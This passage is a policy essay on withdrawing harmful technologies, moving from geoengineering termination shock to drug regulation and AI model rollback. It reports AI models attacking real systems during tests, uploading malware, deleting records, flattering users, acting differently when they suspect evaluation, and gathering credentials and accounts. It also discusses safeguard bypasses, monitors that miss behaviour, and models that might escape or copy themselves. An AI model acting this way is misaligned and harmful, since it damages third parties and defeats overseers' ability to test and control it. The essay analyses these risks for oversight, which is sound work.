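The Carnegie Endowment's *geoengineering assessing risks in the era of planetary security* (2025) lists termination shock as one of three global catastrophic risks from geoengineering. In June 2026 the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte published an article in the *Guardian* under a headline urging readers to trust expert warnings about the risks to the planet. Robock circulated it to a geoengineering mailing list in *'Termination shock'* (2026). Pierrehumbert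 had long held this view, and Parker and Irvine cited his 2015 article among those claiming that a programme would have to continue for centuries or even millennia. Three months after the *Guardian* article, another scientist argued in New York that solar geoengineering deserved serious consideration, according to *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026).

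### Leaving gradually

Parker and Irvine argue that a large programme could be stopped, contrary to a common claim. They calculate that operators should take 50 years to withdraw each degree of cooling to keep the added warming to 0.2°C per decade. Under the 2026 proposal on safety requirements, systems would have to be able to phase down over "years to a decade". That would be slow enough for a small programme, but the table shows that phasing down a large one over the same period would still cause a severe shock.

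During a slow exit, someone has to keep flying the aircraft, measuring the haze and paying for both, even after governments have decided that they no longer want the programme. Halfway through a 100-year exit from 2°C of cooling, the remaining particles would still mask 1°C of warming. A sudden stop at that point would cause about 0.55°C of warming over the next ten years. Tang and Kemp note that operators should also reduce injections within weeks of a large volcanic eruption, and perhaps increase them in the opposite hemisphere.

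Any exit also leaves the world with the full warming from its greenhouse gases. Lowering the temperature would then require removing carbon dioxide from the air. Skeptical Science, a climate education website, puts the cost of reversing even 0.1°C of warming this way at tens of trillions of dollars. The site also warns that people could be trapped, with carbon removal too expensive and stopping too harmful. Some researchers therefore argue that nobody should start solar geoengineering without deep emissions cuts or a funded plan for carbon removal.

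The same difficulty can arise whenever an intervention hides a problem that keeps growing. Farmers who drain peat soils, for example, make the land sink, so their pumps have to hold back more water each decade and a breakdown causes a deeper flood. *The Geoengineering Put* assumes that damage from stopping at first rises faster than the masked warming. If damage rose with the square of that warming, stopping a programme that masked an extra 0.02°C each year would do 25 times as much harm after 50 years as after 10.

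The harm from stopping gives almost everyone a reason to keep a large programme going, including people the programme harms. Parker and Irvine call this a double-edged sword. If many countries can run the programme, no single country can cause a shock by stopping, but a poor country that loses rainfall because of the programme may also be unable to end it.

They therefore recommend starting slowly and watching for harm while the cooling is only a few tenths of a degree, when governments could stop suddenly without much danger. But natural variation can hide the effects of so little cooling, especially on rainfall in a single region. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, since the harms may become clear only once the programme is too large to stop quickly.

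## Which of these mechanisms work for AI

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy and nobody can recall the copies. Rollback, expiry dates and withdrawal orders all depend on someone keeping control of the model and on evidence of harm, which is harder to get for AI than for drugs.

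*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the conditions that make drug approval workable. Regulators can identify each product, the firm behind it and the tests the firm runs. They know most of the harms to look for and can measure them, and few firms could sell a new drug in secret. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, does not yet meet several of these conditions. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the two main obstacles are that rules on testing and release would be hard to enforce and that there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

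### Withdrawing and replacing models

A developer that controls access to its model can restrict it without shutting it down. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how the developer can block particular users, cap how often people use the model, switch off some of its abilities or ban high-stakes uses. These narrower measures matter because a shutdown can break every product that customers have built on the model. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, but few other products can have depended on either by then.

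In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. That night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults.

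The rollback restored the old model but could not undo any decisions that users had made on the new one's advice.

OpenAI's next reversal brought back a model it had withdrawn. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted that customers got no deprecation period, the time usually given to prepare for a product's withdrawal. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was again a standard option for all paying customers, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

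Both reversals were technically easy because OpenAI had kept the old model and ran every copy of it. The August withdrawal failed because users objected. OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o for safety reasons, so reversing the decision was reasonable, but users might object just as strongly to a withdrawal made for safety.

### Effects that withdrawal does not reach

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them.

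In the most serious incident, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

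Erasing every copy of these models would not have restored the deleted records or removed the package from the fifteen systems. The owners of those systems had to repair them, and they could only do so if they knew about the attack. Anthropic notified everyone affected, but one incident from January 2026 went unnoticed until August because the company's first search missed some of the records.

A similar incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models. Its staff had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These incidents all happened in tests, so the power to withdraw products from the market would not have prevented them.

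### What a confirmatory trial would measure

A test before release resembles a surrogate endpoint, since it stands in for how the model will affect people once it is in use. OpenAI calls its evaluations a proxy for usefulness. Before the April 2025 update, it also gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. These results looked good, so OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off".

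The surrogate failed because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and it thinks this weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Training on a surrogate makes it a less reliable test, because the model may learn to improve the score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

A confirmatory trial would have to measure that outcome directly. For GPT-4o, researchers could have randomly assigned consenting users to the old or new version for several months, then compared their health, work and relationships. For a model that carries out tasks on its own, they could count how often it took unauthorised actions and record what those actions damaged.

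Collecting enough cases would be easier than in a drug trial. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day takes less than five minutes to reach the 30,000 needed to rule out a rate of harm above 1 in 10,000. But someone must recognise each harm, and a conversation that leads a user to quit a job or stop taking a medicine may look harmless in the company's records.

Searching those records also takes a lot of work. After missing the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. The January incident took about seven months to find, so a company that deletes customers' conversations earlier could not search for a similar one after that long.

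Researchers also need to know that their results apply to the model on sale. A drug's molecule stays the same from one patient to the next, but developers keep modifying AI models, and some customers retrain them for special purposes or connect them to new software. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say when a modified model counts as a new product, or to combine evidence from different versions.

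Even if regulators solved these problems, they would still have to make companies finish the trials. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 follow-up commitments. Regulators also couldn't use a confirmatory trial to find out whether a model causes a catastrophe, because they would have to wait for one to happen.

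### A drug does not recognise its trial

A drug acts on the body in the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, although patients and doctors may behave differently if they know who received it. But an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96 percent of cases. This does not mean the model was sure it was being tested, and a model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, but testers cannot assume that it will.

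Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs. By the rule of three, its rate of bad behaviour is below about 0.3 percent. But if in 960 of those runs the model considered that it might be in a test, and this could have changed its behaviour, only the other 40 show how it acts without that suspicion. Those 40 runs rule out only rates above about 7.5 percent. Even that is optimistic, because the situations that raised no suspicion may differ from ordinary use in other ways.

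Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the UK AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model has written that nothing is real.

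Anthropic reached a similar view of its own incidents. It had first described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make the surroundings look more real, the model more readily admitted that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

Developers could make tests more realistic or examine a model's internal workings. Both would help, but neither gives the assurance of a drug trial, where the molecule acts the same whether or not it is being tested. Anthropic's study of Mythos 5's internal activity found only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state. Realistic tests can also be dangerous, because a model that cannot tell a test from the real world may treat the real world as a test.

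### Who can order a withdrawal

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

The known uses of these powers have been mild. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the kind of test in which these models caused damage. If they are right, the Commission could restrict a model's sale but could not regulate such tests.

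Under the European law, a model stays on the market by default until the Commission acts. In the United States, a model also stays available unless the government finds a legal basis for stopping it, and in June 2026 the government used export controls. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners on 9 June, and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

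Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It could have kept serving Americans if it had already built a way to identify them. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

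The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers and left everyone else without the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its argument is hard to weigh against the government's because the order gave no specific details.

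The company added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. When the filter blocks a request, an older model handles it.

Critics objected mainly to the procedure. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supported a government power to block unsafe models but called for a transparent process set out in law. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes drug-style approval but argued that the improvised system was in some ways worse, because companies had no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. The order resembles the FDA's sudden stop on Elevidys. A law could require the same remedy, a quick hearing afterwards, and require the government to publish its reasons.

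As of 4 December 2026, Congress was considering three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. The AI policy news outlet Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What else it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
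| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended harm to others |

The MONITOR Act would change the default, since a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it.

Control over release would also give a regulator more influence than fines do. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies comply because they cannot sell anything without approval, whereas rich technology firms can budget for fines. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies try to stay on good terms with the regulator because their future profits depend on new products. Leading AI companies release new models often, so they would probably have the same incentive.

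A permission that expires could work for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer can switch the model off on the expiry date. It would also fit the short lives of these products. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and was retiring it by February 2026. But copies of a model on other people's computers would keep working after the permission expired.

### Changes approved in advance

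The FDA has a way to regulate AI that changes after approval, but only for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The 2022 law that reformed accelerated approval also let the FDA approve planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

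In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks and benefits. Once the FDA has approved the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another review.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still detects at least 95 percent of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If the retrained version detects only 93 percent, the manufacturer has to keep the old one. Teaching the program to look for tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new review. As with the tables for duck hunting, everyone knows the permitted responses before the results arrive.

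A device like this has a defined use and a result that doctors can check, but a general-purpose model has neither because people keep finding new uses for it. OpenAI said that users had been turning to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. A plan approved in 2024 would therefore probably not have included a test for flattery.

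A plan that required separate tests of every change might still have missed the April 2025 fault. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial by itself and that combining them caused the trouble. A plan for a general model would therefore have to require tests of the complete update and allow a new concern to stop it. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user tests look good, but the company decides whether it has kept that promise.

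These plans would work best for narrow products built on general models, such as a program that summarises medical notes. The program's maker would also need notice when the supplier changed the underlying model.

### Speed, copies and dependence

AI changes much faster than drugs do. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a one-year trial could outlast several versions. The problem is worst for slow harms, such as a gradual loss of skill or growing emotional dependence. Withdrawals can match this pace, but gathering evidence takes longer. OpenAI reversed its faulty update in days, and the US government stopped Fable 5 three days after its release.

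Researchers could partly solve this by studying the product together with its updates, for example by comparing people who use a regularly updated assistant with people who do not use one. This could reveal a harm common to many versions, but not which update caused it or whether the latest version still has the fault.

Carpenter and Ezell reply that drug regulation also took a long time to develop. American officials gained the power to remove drugs from sale in 1906, but companies did not have to prove until 1962 that their drugs worked. AI regulators could start with reporting rules and learn from experience. Yet Carpenter and Ezell concede that the most severe risks might leave conditions "from which it is hard to escape", in which case regulators taking a gradual approach would learn the main lesson too late.

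None of these mechanisms deals adequately with copies of a model that have already spread. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their scheme because nobody can enforce restrictions on them. Theft creates a similar problem. Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug poses little risk on a shelf, while someone might steal and run a model that its developer never released. Regulators may be able to detect the training of a large new model from the computing power it uses, but this does not help them find a copy of an old one. A developer can run a model on its own servers for a while before publishing its weights, so that some faults appear while it can still withdraw the model.

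Dependence is easier to plan for. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers tell customers in their contracts that access may be restricted, and prepare a substitute, such as a weaker model or human staff, for those who provide critical services. A developer could also close a model to new users first, as Canada did with the drug Tavneos, and give existing users time to leave.

Advance notice may not satisfy people who are attached to a particular model. Fortune (2026) reported that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live interview with Altman that February, as OpenAI prepared to retire the model. If criminals are already using a model to attack hospitals, a long notice period also gives them more time to do so. The developer has to weigh that harm against the harm from withdrawing it abruptly.

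Competition adds to the pressure to keep a model on the market, because a company that withdraws one may lose its customers to a rival that keeps selling an equally risky one. A withdrawal order covering every comparable model would remove that disadvantage, but only within the regulator's jurisdiction.

### Systems that might resist withdrawal

Unlike a drug or a canister of nuclear waste, an AI system might act to stop people from withdrawing it. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a deceptive AI system might recognise when people were testing or monitoring it and behave well until it could escape their controls.

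The 2026 incidents were not examples of this. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task or had tried to evade oversight. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it usually continued the attack when researchers reran the scenario.

But the incidents did show some of the abilities that resistance would require. Mythos 5 tried to use other people's login details for payment services, looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, and finally opened an email account with a free provider. It did this to complete a hacking exercise, but a system trying to rent computers beyond its developer's control would need to do similar things.

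Monitoring offers some protection. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of the incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

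Developers can also keep the shutdown controls out of the model's reach and test the model on computers with no outside connection. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents during testing. These precautions work as long as the isolation holds, but in those tests it had failed without anyone noticing. If a capable system copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, switching off the original would leave the copies running, and they might hide from anyone looking for them.
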